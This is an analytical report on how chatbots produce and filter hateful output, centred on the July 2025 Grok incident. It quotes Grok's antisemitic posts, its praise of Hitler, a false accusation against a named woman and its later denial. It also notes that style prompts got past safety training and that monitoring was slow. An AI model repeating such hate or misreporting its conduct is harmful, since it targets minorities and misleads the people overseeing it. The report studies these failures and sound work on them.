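The mix of texts can also distort comparisons between chatbots. *HateBench* reported that filters did worse on text from newer models. Becker and colleagues found a similar gap using the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of hateful texts that the filter catches:

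F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Omni-moderation scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on text from GPT-4. Much of the gap could come from the share of hateful texts in each set, which was about 72% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for GPT-4. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.84 on the first set and 0.46 on the second. Another possible reason is that newer models write subtler hate.

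### Hateful words and hateful meanings

Filters learn which words tend to appear in hateful text, so they can mistake harmless uses of those words for hate and miss hate that avoids them. The five filters that Hartmann and colleagues tested made both errors. They used texts from HateXplain, which consists of short social media posts with mostly explicit hate, and from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults. Half of the texts they used from each collection were hateful.

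| Filter | False alarms, explicit collection | Misses, explicit collection | False alarms, implicit collection | Misses, implicit collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |

On the explicit collection, all five filters wrongly flagged at least 40% of harmless posts. On the implicit collection, OpenAI's and Perspective's filters missed more than half of the hateful texts. These results are from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the filter in the table.

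Names of groups were a large part of the problem. Hartmann and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to a score and found that the filters often relied on terms such as "black". In one test, Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews, half of them hateful and half harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones. The filters also flagged people arguing against hate speech, because rebuttals repeat its vocabulary. They flagged members of minorities who used slurs they had reclaimed, so they can silence the people they are meant to protect.

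Filters still flag harmless text as hateful. In one of the tests by Becker and colleagues, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts as hateful towards gay people and wrongly flagged another 508. One text that the filters wrongly flagged was by someone who said they were glad to be gay. The researchers had chosen thresholds that gave the best overall score, and the false alarms disappeared when they went back to the thresholds from the original study. A setting that looks best on average can therefore still be terrible for one group.

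Hateful text that avoids slurs is harder for filters to catch. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) took openly hateful statements and generated 4,745 texts that support the same conclusions in reasonable-sounding language. A text might say that crime harms a community, which most people believe, and then claim that a particular group is increasing crime in the town. Neither statement proposes driving the group out, but a reader who accepts both is close to that conclusion.

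Specialised hate detectors, general language models and dedicated safety models all did worse on these texts than on open hate. Detection improved significantly when the models were given the missing steps of the argument, which suggests that they had trouble working out the implied conclusion. The comparison is somewhat biased against the filters, because the program that generated the texts kept only candidates that had passed an external safety filter, so the easiest ones to catch were already gone. The results show that such texts exist and that many systems miss them, but not how often chatbots produce them.

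Sometimes the evidence isn't in the text, as when a chatbot simply agrees with a hateful message. The same difficulty affects people's posts. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) used language models to find antisemitic posts and tested the models with and without information about the person posting, reasoning that it would help them distinguish someone describing or criticising an antisemitic claim from someone making it. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 score of 83% when following detailed written definitions. Another reached 79% and worked about five times as fast. For a filter that has to work while the user waits, the faster model might be the better choice despite its extra mistakes.

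The labels used to score filters are also uncertain. Becker and colleagues compared a larger language model's labels with those people had given the original *HateBench* texts, and the two sets differed on 13.6% of the texts. In most of those cases, the model labelled the text hateful and people had not. A filter can't get a perfect score against labels that careful judges dispute, and its error rates would change with different judges.

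### When the picture changes the words

An image can make harmless words hateful. A compliment about how someone smells becomes an insult next to a picture of a skunk, though both are harmless on their own. A chatbot that accepts images can in principle read the words and picture together, but separate checks on text and images can stop the chatbot before it does so.

Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. They asked it to judge 500 memes from a public collection of hateful and harmless ones, and it refused to process 144. For each refusal, they sent the image again without the words and with a neutral request to analyse it. GPT-4o mini refused 72 of these images, and they attributed those refusals to an image filter. It accepted the other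 72, so they attributed the original refusals of those memes to a text filter.

Some of the refusals were clearly mistakes. GPT-4o mini refused a popular meme of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, even when given the picture alone. It also refused a harmless meme about India's development since independence in 1947, though it accepted the picture alone. A photograph of Adolf Hitler also triggered a refusal, which is less surprising but still a problem for a history teacher.

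The experiment is weaker evidence for two separate filters than Selvanayagam and Kurti suggest. They never sent the words alone, so when the model accepted an image alone, its original refusal could have come from either the words or the combination. A model reading both together would also react to the combination. The model's own safety training could have produced the refusals too. The accuracy figures are also doubtful, because the results that supposedly leave out refusals cover 487 memes when only 343 should remain. The experiment does show that GPT-4o mini refused harmless memes, and that the picture alone was enough to cause half of its refusals.

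### Hateful material in a harmless request

People often ask chatbots to do harmless tasks, such as translating, summarising or tidying up, on text that they didn't write and that may be harmful. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models handled such requests. They used a model without safety training to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, then combined each text with nine everyday tasks.

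The models were much more likely to pass on harmful material than to produce their own. Averaged across the models, translation produced harmful output in 51% of cases, summarising in 40% and polishing the prose in 32%. Writing something new on the same topic did so in only 7%.

For each harmful text, GPT-5.2 gave harmful output in an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks. The older GPT-4 Turbo did so in 1.9, and Llama 3, a small model from Meta, in 0.2, so a newer model was not necessarily more cautious. Harmful output was least common for hate, at an average of 0.88 tasks, compared with 4.8 for graphic violence. GPT-5.2, however, averaged 1.4 tasks for hate and 2.3 for hate combined with threats.

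Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation filter to decide which outputs were harmful. On a sample of 600, filters of this type agreed with human judgements about 80% of the time, so their counts of harmful outputs contain some of the errors that this kind of study is meant to measure.

It is also debatable whether a faithful translation of hateful text is a failure. Chu and colleagues compare the chatbot to a professional translator, whose code of ethics may require refusing material that would harm the public. But people have good reasons to translate hate, such as finding out what a threatening letter says or preparing evidence for a court. A chatbot that always refused would be useless to them, but one that never refused would help propagandists reach readers in another language. A filter that scores only the text can't distinguish these uses, because the words are the same. In further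 tests on hateful texts, telling the models to check the material for safety before starting made harmful output much less common, but such a check could also stop someone from finding out what a threatening letter says.

### Weaker protection outside English

Filters and chatbots have far more text to learn from in English than in most other languages. In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared how GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 handled questions about the Iran war in English and Persian. *Lost in Translation* (ADL, 2026), released on 8 July, concludes that all four identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English.

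One question used a Persian adjective meaning "Jewlike", a common everyday insult. In English, Gemini called the term an antisemitic trope or refused to answer, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and geopolitical strategy. When asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok replied in English that there was no credible evidence and that the phrase echoed conspiracy theories. One of its Persian answers said Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

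ADL attributes the difference between the English and Persian answers largely to the training text, because English sources often explain why a phrase is antisemitic, while Persian sources more often simply use it. This is plausible, but the test couldn't confirm it. The Persian answers were also shorter and more out of date, and some treated the war as hypothetical, so part of the difference comes from a general weakness in Persian rather than a specific failure to recognise hate.

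ADL gives no failure rates. Its researchers read the answers and described patterns, starting from another language model's summaries. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 and some of the key examples. ADL says it asked four models eight questions ten times in each language, which would produce 640 answers, but it reports 800. Ten questions would produce 800, and the appendix refers to a "Prompt 10". ADL wrote the questions with a conspiracy-minded user in mind. The examples are convincing evidence of a difference between the languages, but they don't show how often a typical Persian speaker would encounter it. ADL's separate AI Index, in which Grok did worst of six models according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), addresses a different question.

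Many of the Persian answers would be hard for any output filter to catch, because the chatbot's mistake was to ignore an insult in the question. The answer itself may be a polite paragraph about geopolitics with nothing hateful in it. A filter would have to process the question too, recognise the insult in Persian and detect that the answer didn't address it.

ADL tested complete chatbots, so its results can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the models' training. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested filters directly in ten African languages. First, 155 experts from six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, helped to write questions. Language models turned these into safety rules and into conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated both into the ten languages. The filters had to identify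 the violations. Hate speech was one of five themes, which also included misinformation and stereotypes. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the filters.

| Filter | Everything in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
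| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |

Most of the filters got much worse outside English. PolyGuard, a filter trained on many languages, didn't, but its English score was already low. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard dropped by 14 points when only the conversation was in an African language and another 29 when the rules were too. A company that uses it could therefore keep its rules in English, even for conversations in Yoruba or Zulu. Some of the decline may come from machine translation, which often handled the rules worse than the conversations, although the researchers discarded the poorest translations.

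Some models are more vulnerable to harmful requests in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages, from 61 configurations of commercial models, and found this pattern in 22 of the configurations. One possible explanation is that a model that barely understands a harmful request may also be unable to fulfil it. The study tested the models' refusals rather than filters, and it covered many harms besides hate. A company has to test its safeguards in Persian or Hausa to know how they perform in those languages.

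### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Better training data could reduce all of these errors, but some researchers have proved that in certain circumstances no filter could eliminate them.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) begins with filters that check the user's prompt. It proves that for any varied enough source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, but cannot be distinguished from the innocent ones by any filter that runs significantly faster than the model.

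The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to create but take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve. Cryptographers have proposed ways to make them, but the puzzles' security rests on unproven assumptions. The filter's developer may query the model while building the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals when it runs. The filter must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, or it could succeed by blocking everything.

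A second theorem covers filters that check the output. For every language model, there is a second one that takes about as long to run and whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it runs longer than the models do. This result also depends on time-lock puzzles.

Both theorems show that such models exist, but not that ChatGPT or Grok is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their first proof may behave in a contrived way. It also misbehaves only when given specially constructed prompts, which a football fan asking for a rude joke would not write. They also point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in the text. Most slurs and open praise for Nazis are easy to recognise. Politely argued hate is harder to judge, mainly because its meaning depends on context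 and people disagree about it. The theorems are about computing time, and more of it would not settle those disagreements.

The theorems imply that no company can truthfully promise that its fast external filter would make every model safe, whoever is using it. For prompt filters, a company could avoid the theorem's conditions by using a filter as powerful as the chatbot. Ball and colleagues reply that the company would then need to make sure the filter was safe, the same problem it had with the chatbot.

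Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, ask how much harm remains when a filter gets more chances to find a safe reply. They assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely but never impossible. If *P* is the model's probability distribution before safety training and *P′* the distribution afterwards, then for every prompt *x* and reply *y*:

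if P(y | x) > 0, then P′(y | x) > 0

Some filters can query the model at most *q* times before choosing a reply, for example by generating *q* drafts and sending the one that looks safest. According to one argument, the rate of harmful replies from such a filter can't fall below some positive number c(q), called a harm floor. A filter with more queries may have a lower floor, and the argument doesn't settle whether the floor approaches zero as *q* grows. The argument applies only to filters that must choose one of the model's own replies. A filter that can substitute a fixed refusal could always avoid harm by refusing everything, but this would make the chatbot useless.

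The experiments measured the harm that remained with different numbers of queries. These are the results for the simplest filter, which generated several drafts and chose the one with the lowest risk score based on keywords:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

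Most of the improvement came from the first 16 queries. Dutt and colleagues describe the rates as levelling off above zero, but the largest model's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, which is as consistent with a slow decline as with a plateau.

A shortage of safe drafts is unlikely to explain the remaining harm. If each draft from the largest model had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful less than once in a billion times. Either some prompts produced harmful drafts almost every time, or the filter often failed to identify the safe ones. Generating more drafts does little to fix either problem, but a better-trained model or a more accurate filter might help.

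These percentages don't measure everyday hate speech, because the prompts were adversarial, many were about hacking, and hate was not tested separately. Keywords also determined which outputs counted as harmful, so a reply could count as harmful because of its words, and a politely hateful one could count as safe. The assumption about safety training is more relevant to ordinary chatbots. If training makes a hateful reply very unlikely but not impossible, and the filter misses some of those that appear, a chatbot that answers enough people will eventually send one.

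## What went wrong with Grok in July 2025?

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X for much of the day. There were far too many posts for this to be an occasional filter failure. xAI later blamed an update that had reintroduced a set of old instructions to the model. The explanation is unusually specific for an AI company, and parts of it hold up well, but other parts don't fit the posts. xAI also did not explain in its statement why its tests and filters failed to stop them.

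### From Friday's announcement to Tuesday's shutdown

In June, Elon Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer that attributed more of the recent political violence to the right than to the left. On Friday 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday evening, according to the news article *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, the company added lines to Grok's published system prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

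Grok had posted antisemitic stereotypes before those lines appeared. When a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, it answered "Yes" and named Jewish executives. That same weekend it blamed cuts by Musk and Donald Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, so its answers did not all favor one political side.

xAI gave the times of the update and the shutdown in its later statement. Some of the other times come from PolitiFact and from Peters, in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*. All are in Pacific time.

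| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces the improvement |
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI publishes the "politically incorrect" instruction |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | An update adds old instructions to what Grok reads |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies and starts investigating |
| Tuesday, about 3 pm | Grok disowns a post praising Hitler |
| Tuesday, 3:13 pm | xAI disables Grok's replies on X |
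| Tuesday, about 4 pm | The Grok account announces that xAI is removing posts |
| Tuesday, by 6:50 pm | xAI has removed the "politically incorrect" instruction |
| Wednesday 9 July | Musk blames Grok's compliance with users |
| Night of 11–12 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

The update was live for about 16 hours, much of it overnight in the United States. The shutdown was more gradual than xAI's timing suggests. Peters wrote that Grok still answered with images, but no text, after the removal notice, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the images later stopped too.

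In one of the most widely seen threads, Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." NPR found what appeared to be the source video on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged seemed unrelated to the woman. A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." CBS News reported that Grok said several times that it had misidentified the woman but then brought up Steinberg again, sometimes in the same conversation.

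Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. A group of senators and House members wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

### The instructions xAI blamed

xAI apologised for "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported, and traced it to "an upstream code path". This was apparently part of the software that prepares what the model reads. xAI said the update had triggered an unintended action that appended a list of deprecated instructions. Most of them look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links.

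xAI ran ablations to find the harmful instructions, removing parts of the system to see whether its behaviour changed. It blamed three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

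None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. But Grok read the thread as part of its context, so an instruction to match the tone of a hostile thread would favour a hostile reply. The line about offending people would have made restraint less likely. Grok's own reply then became part of the thread and could influence the next one. Users got similar results in March 2026 by asking for "vulgar" posts, which suggests that a request about style can be enough to get past Grok's safety training.

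Ablation is the right kind of test for this explanation, but xAI's statement doesn't give the results, so outsiders can't tell how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each instruction. xAI also quoted its instructions loosely. It blamed a command to "follow the tone and context", but that wording doesn't appear in the list it published.

Some independent evidence supports the claim that the instructions were old. The list described Grok as "extremely skeptical", a phrase that *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* had quoted from the prompts xAI published in May. Fortune (2025) also dated the warning against deferring to mainstream authority or media to about two months before the July failure. However, Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend was missing from the history of the published prompts.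 xAI may have stopped using the line before it began publishing its prompts, or used the line without publishing it.

Many people suspected that the "politically incorrect" instruction had caused the behavior, especially after xAI removed it. But xAI did not list it among the lines it blamed, and soon restored a version of it. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the new version required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI evidently thought the idea behind the instruction was sound.

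In a less noticed edit, xAI expanded the warning about media bias in Sunday's prompt to cover "media and X users". *No, Grok, No*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes an observer, Wyatt Walls, who said that a larger change two days before the line's removal had deleted warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. xAI's statement covers only the accidental update that told Grok to match the tone of X posts. If Walls was right, xAI had deliberately removed a safeguard against unreliable X posts shortly before that update.

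### Did users provoke it?

Musk blamed the posts on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This was true of some of them. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust". The question that led to the Hitler answer treated Jews as a problem to be dealt with, and it appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab. A user seems to have prompted one of the "MechaHitler" posts by offering Grok a choice of two offensive names, though thezvi thought this was not much of a trick.

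Screenshots also give a distorted picture of what Grok was posting, because people share the worst replies. They may not show the full prompt either, since messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions.

Musk's explanation does not account for other posts. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) quotes a post in which the historian Angus Johnston called the accounts from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". Johnston wrote that one of the most widely shared examples was "initiated by Grok with no previous bigoted posting in the thread", and that several users pushed back "to no avail". The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* also reported antisemitic comments without clear prompting.

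Johnston's example rules out user manipulation as a complete explanation, but it is weaker evidence against xAI's account. It counts against xAI's claim that Grok reinforced hate speech in the same thread, since there was none to reinforce. A bot that matched the tone around it should also have become milder when users objected. But xAI's broader claim was that the update made Grok susceptible to "existing X user posts", and Grok may have read posts from outside the thread.

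The Steinberg thread suggests that it did. The Forward noted that the reply seemed unrelated to the photo, so its claims must have come from elsewhere. Several users told Grok that it appeared to be using far-right troll accounts, and a post that thezvi quoted described "Cindy Steinberg" as a troll account created to make people angry. Grok could have picked up both the accusation and the sneer from posts that nobody in the thread had mentioned. Checking this would require the full context Grok had when it replied, which xAI's statement does not include.

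On X, it can be hard to tell who prompted a reply from Grok. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of group conversations involving Grok, gives an example that starts with a link about Hitler's opinion on women. A second user asked Grok whether the translation was accurate, and a third tagged Grok again with another link. Grok answered that the translation matched Hitler's views. The question was reasonable, but the answer depended on material that other users had posted.

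### Was the model really unchanged?

In an August letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the failure "a bug, plain and simple". According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, Lim said xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning in the incident. The problem was confined to the software that connected Grok to X.

The best evidence for this is that the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally while the public one was praising Hitler. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions or other text they received. thezvi reported the contrast but suspected fine-tuning, arguing that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini "would not have caused anything like this". But that judgement was based on experience, and thezvi made it before xAI published the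 longer list of instructions.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who had worked at Twitter, also thought a change in training more likely than a system prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that relying on one prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Both spoke before xAI gave its explanation, and neither had seen inside its systems.

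Some of this disagreement may come from people talking about different dates. xAI could have changed the model a few days before 7 July, even if it didn't change it that night. Musk announced an improvement on 4 July, and the stereotypes about Hollywood followed that weekend. Those replies were milder than Tuesday's and attributed some of their claims to "critics", but the update that xAI blamed cannot have caused them because it came later. The cause might have been a new version of the model, or the new published instructions if xAI was using them before it published them. xAI didn't say in its statement what had improved on 4 July.

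Even if the model was unchanged and new instructions were the immediate cause of the posts, the model was still partly at fault. A few lines about tone would not have taught it antisemitic catchphrases, so it must have learned them in training or found them in posts on X. Its safety training also failed to stop it from using them.

A good test would run the same threads through the July version of Grok, with and without the old instructions, and then repeat this with another company's model. If only Grok became hateful, its training would be partly to blame, whereas hateful replies from both models would suggest that the instructions were dangerous in themselves. xAI said that it had simulated the original threads after its fix, so it had the material for the Grok half of this test. No outside group appears to have published the comparison.

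According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters used Grok's API, the interface for software developers, to ask 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used over time. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok gave no answer under the May prompt but answered under the 6 July prompt. The Times concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. The test is good evidence that the published instructions affected Grok's answers, but it measured political leaning rather than antisemitism and did not recreate the threads on X.

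*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a harmless-looking instruction can have a large effect on a model that training has already made vulnerable. It tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had acquired a Hitler persona through fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, they identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. Adding "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised this to 69%, while a different instruction about roleplaying lowered it to zero. The researchers had trained these models to behave strangely, so the percentages don't apply to Grok. But the results suggest that blaming only the prompt or only the model may be a mistake, because the effect of an instruction depends on the model's training.

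### Why didn't tests or filters stop it?

xAI described a fairly thorough testing process. Before connecting a new model to Grok's account on X, it tests the model alone and then the whole system, including how the system prompt handles different kinds of X users. Lim also told Congress that xAI carried out "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok.

If so, xAI should have run those tests on the 7 July update. Perhaps it did and found nothing, or perhaps it tested a version without the extra instructions. Most likely, nobody treated the update as a change to Grok's behaviour, because it was a change to other software and activated the old instructions by accident. We can't tell from xAI's statement which explanation is right. The senators and House members asked whether xAI had used a different testing process for the July update, and whether there had been any warning signs.

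An output filter could still have blocked the posts after the tests failed. Messing said he would at least have run a hate-speech detector on the model's replies. It might have missed "Every damn time", which contains no slur and whose meaning depends on the reader knowing the catchphrase. A reply recommending Hitler as the solution to a problem is much easier to catch. Even a simple counter should have detected the same phrase appearing more than 100 times in an hour.

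It is unclear whether Grok had such a filter. In February, xAI (2025) published a draft risk policy that listed input and output filters among the safeguards the company might use, but described them as covering weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that no effective filter had been in place, though xAI didn't say what it had added.

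The last safeguard was the staff who monitored Grok, and they were slow. xAI noticed the problem on Tuesday morning but did not disable Grok's replies until 3:13 pm, so Grok kept posting for more than three hours even if xAI noticed just before noon. xAI said it acted because of "increased abusive usage", meaning that users had discovered what Grok would now write. xAI could have disabled public replies while it looked for the cause.

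### February, May and control over the instructions

The July failure was at least the third time in 2025 that a change to Grok's instructions had embarrassed xAI. In February, the company patched Grok to stop it from saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Two days later, its prompt included a new instruction to ignore sources that said the two men spread misinformation. Grok revealed this instruction when users asked. In a post that Willison later reproduced, Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

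The next known change came at about 3:15 am on 14 May. Gruber (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt on X. Grok then raised "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. It was still doing so that afternoon, according to 404 Media. Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, which xAI blamed on the same modification.

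As *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reported, xAI promised new safeguards after the May incident. The July failure got around them:

| What xAI promised in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Employees would not be able to change the system prompt without authorisation | Old instructions reached the model through an update to other software |
| xAI would publish the system prompts | The published history lacked one of the instructions that xAI blamed |
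| xAI would monitor Grok constantly | Grok kept posting for hours after xAI had noticed the problem |

The authorisation rule addressed the failures of February and May, when somebody edited the prompt without permission. In July, according to xAI, nobody meant to change Grok's instructions. Restricting who can edit the prompt does little good if other software can add to it afterwards. Publishing the prompt has the same limitation. Willison also pointed out that xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

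A reviewer who read the July instructions might also have approved them. The February and May changes told Grok what to leave out or bring up, so their purpose was fairly obvious. "Reply to the post just like a human" sounds like routine style advice. Its danger became apparent only when Grok applied it to hostile posts, so a review would have had to test the complete system on such posts, with the exact text the model would receive.

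xAI made further changes quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several updates to the "Ask Grok" prompt within one week. Some addressed the problem that Grok 4 was finding the "MechaHitler" meme when it searched for its own surname. Willison recorded the new instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, and a later addition extending it to cases where users asked it to search. Each fix dealt with a way that fetched text had already caused trouble, and the addition suggests that the first attempt had left a gap.

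xAI promised better monitoring and more checks before release after July as well. Its risk framework of June 2026 commits xAI (2026) to a full assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year and says that it "may" run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points. A yearly assessment can't catch a faulty instruction that goes live overnight, so the protection depends on whether a change to the instructions counts as a trigger.

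Grok also seems to have changed without notice after the July failure. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far it endorsed an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times, so anyone comparing only API averages would have missed the change. The paper attributes it to an undocumented change in the web version's configuration, which is likely but unconfirmed.

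## How are hateful outputs found, counted and recorded?

Researchers spotted the unannounced change in Grok's October 2025 scores only because they had tested it twice, two weeks apart. Most hateful replies become known without such testing, when somebody sees one and complains, so the number the public learns about depends partly on who is watching.

### Who notices?

In July 2025, X removed posts by Grok after complaints from users and the ADL, according to a Reuters report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*. Users can report only the replies they see, in their own chats or in public threads. They tend to share the most shocking ones, and rarely share a polite answer that treats a conspiracy theory as an open question. Someone who asked for hateful text in a private chat and got it has no reason to complain.

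Journalists can check that a post is real, question the company and save a copy before anyone deletes it. But they usually start investigating after a post has spread, and they focus on famous chatbots. Campaign groups recognise coded phrases that a reporter or a filter might miss. But they look mainly for the kind of hatred they exist to oppose, which may be one reason so much of the evidence about chatbots concerns antisemitism.

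Outside testers put the same questions to several chatbots, so they know how many answers they got and how many were hateful. Their results can't show how often an ordinary user gets a hateful reply, because the testers chose the questions.

The company that runs a chatbot can see the most. Its logs may hold private chats, filter scores, deleted posts and the full text the model read. As Willison recorded, xAI could rerun the July threads without particular instructions, which nobody outside the company could have done. However, the company's monitoring can detect only what it has decided to look for, and the company chooses what to publish. xAI's public prompts let outsiders see some of Grok's instructions. PolitiFact could report the change to those instructions that weekend because xAI had posted it, but the old lines that xAI later blamed reached the model by another route.

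### 366 flagged replies in a million posts

The largest public count comes from *@GrokSet*, the study of group conversations on X. Its researchers searched for replies by Grok and followed each thread back towards its first post, gathering 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads, dating from March to early October 2025. They then scored Grok's replies with Detoxify, a free program that detects toxic language. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, which implies a total of roughly 400,000 replies by Grok.

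| Label | Score needed | Replies by Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.6 | 150 |
| Toxic, with no more specific label | 0.9 | 117 |
| Insult | 0.9 | 63 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.66 | 36 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.9 | 0 |
| Threat | 0.9 | 0 |
| Identity attack | 0.9 | 0 |

An identity attack is abuse aimed at a group such as Jews or Muslims, so this label is the closest to hateful output. The count of identity attacks is zero, even though the period includes 8 July, when Grok was praising Hitler.

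The way the software assigned labels partly explains this. It first checked whether a reply's general toxicity score was above 0.9. If it was, the software checked severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack in that order, and assigned the first label whose threshold the reply passed. A reply that contained obscenity and also attacked Jews would therefore be labelled obscene. The label counts are consistent with this method, since they add up to exactly 366, one for each reply. A reply that attacked Jews without obscenity, such as "Every damn time", might not have scored above 0.9 in the first check.

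The researchers also collected less in July. In most months they took up to 300 conversations from every six-hour window. They cut this to about 150 in July and the first week of August while they adjusted their software. The faulty update was live for about 16 hours, or roughly three windows, so the collection should include some 450 conversations from that time. If a share *p* of Grok's conversations contained an identity attack, the chance that a random sample of 450 would miss them all is:

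(1 − p)^450

If a failure affects 1 in 150 conversations, the chance that the sample misses it is about 5%. If it affects 1 in 1,000, the chance is 64%. Thin sampling could therefore hide a failure at the lower rate, which might still produce many posts, but it is a poor explanation for missing a much more common one.

Deletion could hide even a common failure. X removed many of the July posts, and *@GrokSet* acknowledges that the worst replies may have been deleted before the researchers could collect them. It therefore calls its toxicity rate a conservative lower bound. The search method probably made the loss worse. It started from Grok's replies, so when a reply had been deleted, the researchers could miss the whole thread without knowing it. They recovered every message in 89.7% of the threads they found, but that figure doesn't account for the threads they missed.

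The available evidence also shrinks as posts are deleted. To protect users' privacy, the researchers released only the posts' identification numbers, annotations and some metadata, so anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from X again. This is fair to people who have deleted their own posts, but it also means that later researchers can't read any Grok posts that X has deleted. Asking Grok doesn't help either, as the AI Incident Database lists a CNBC report from the day after the July posts in which Grok denied having praised Hitler.

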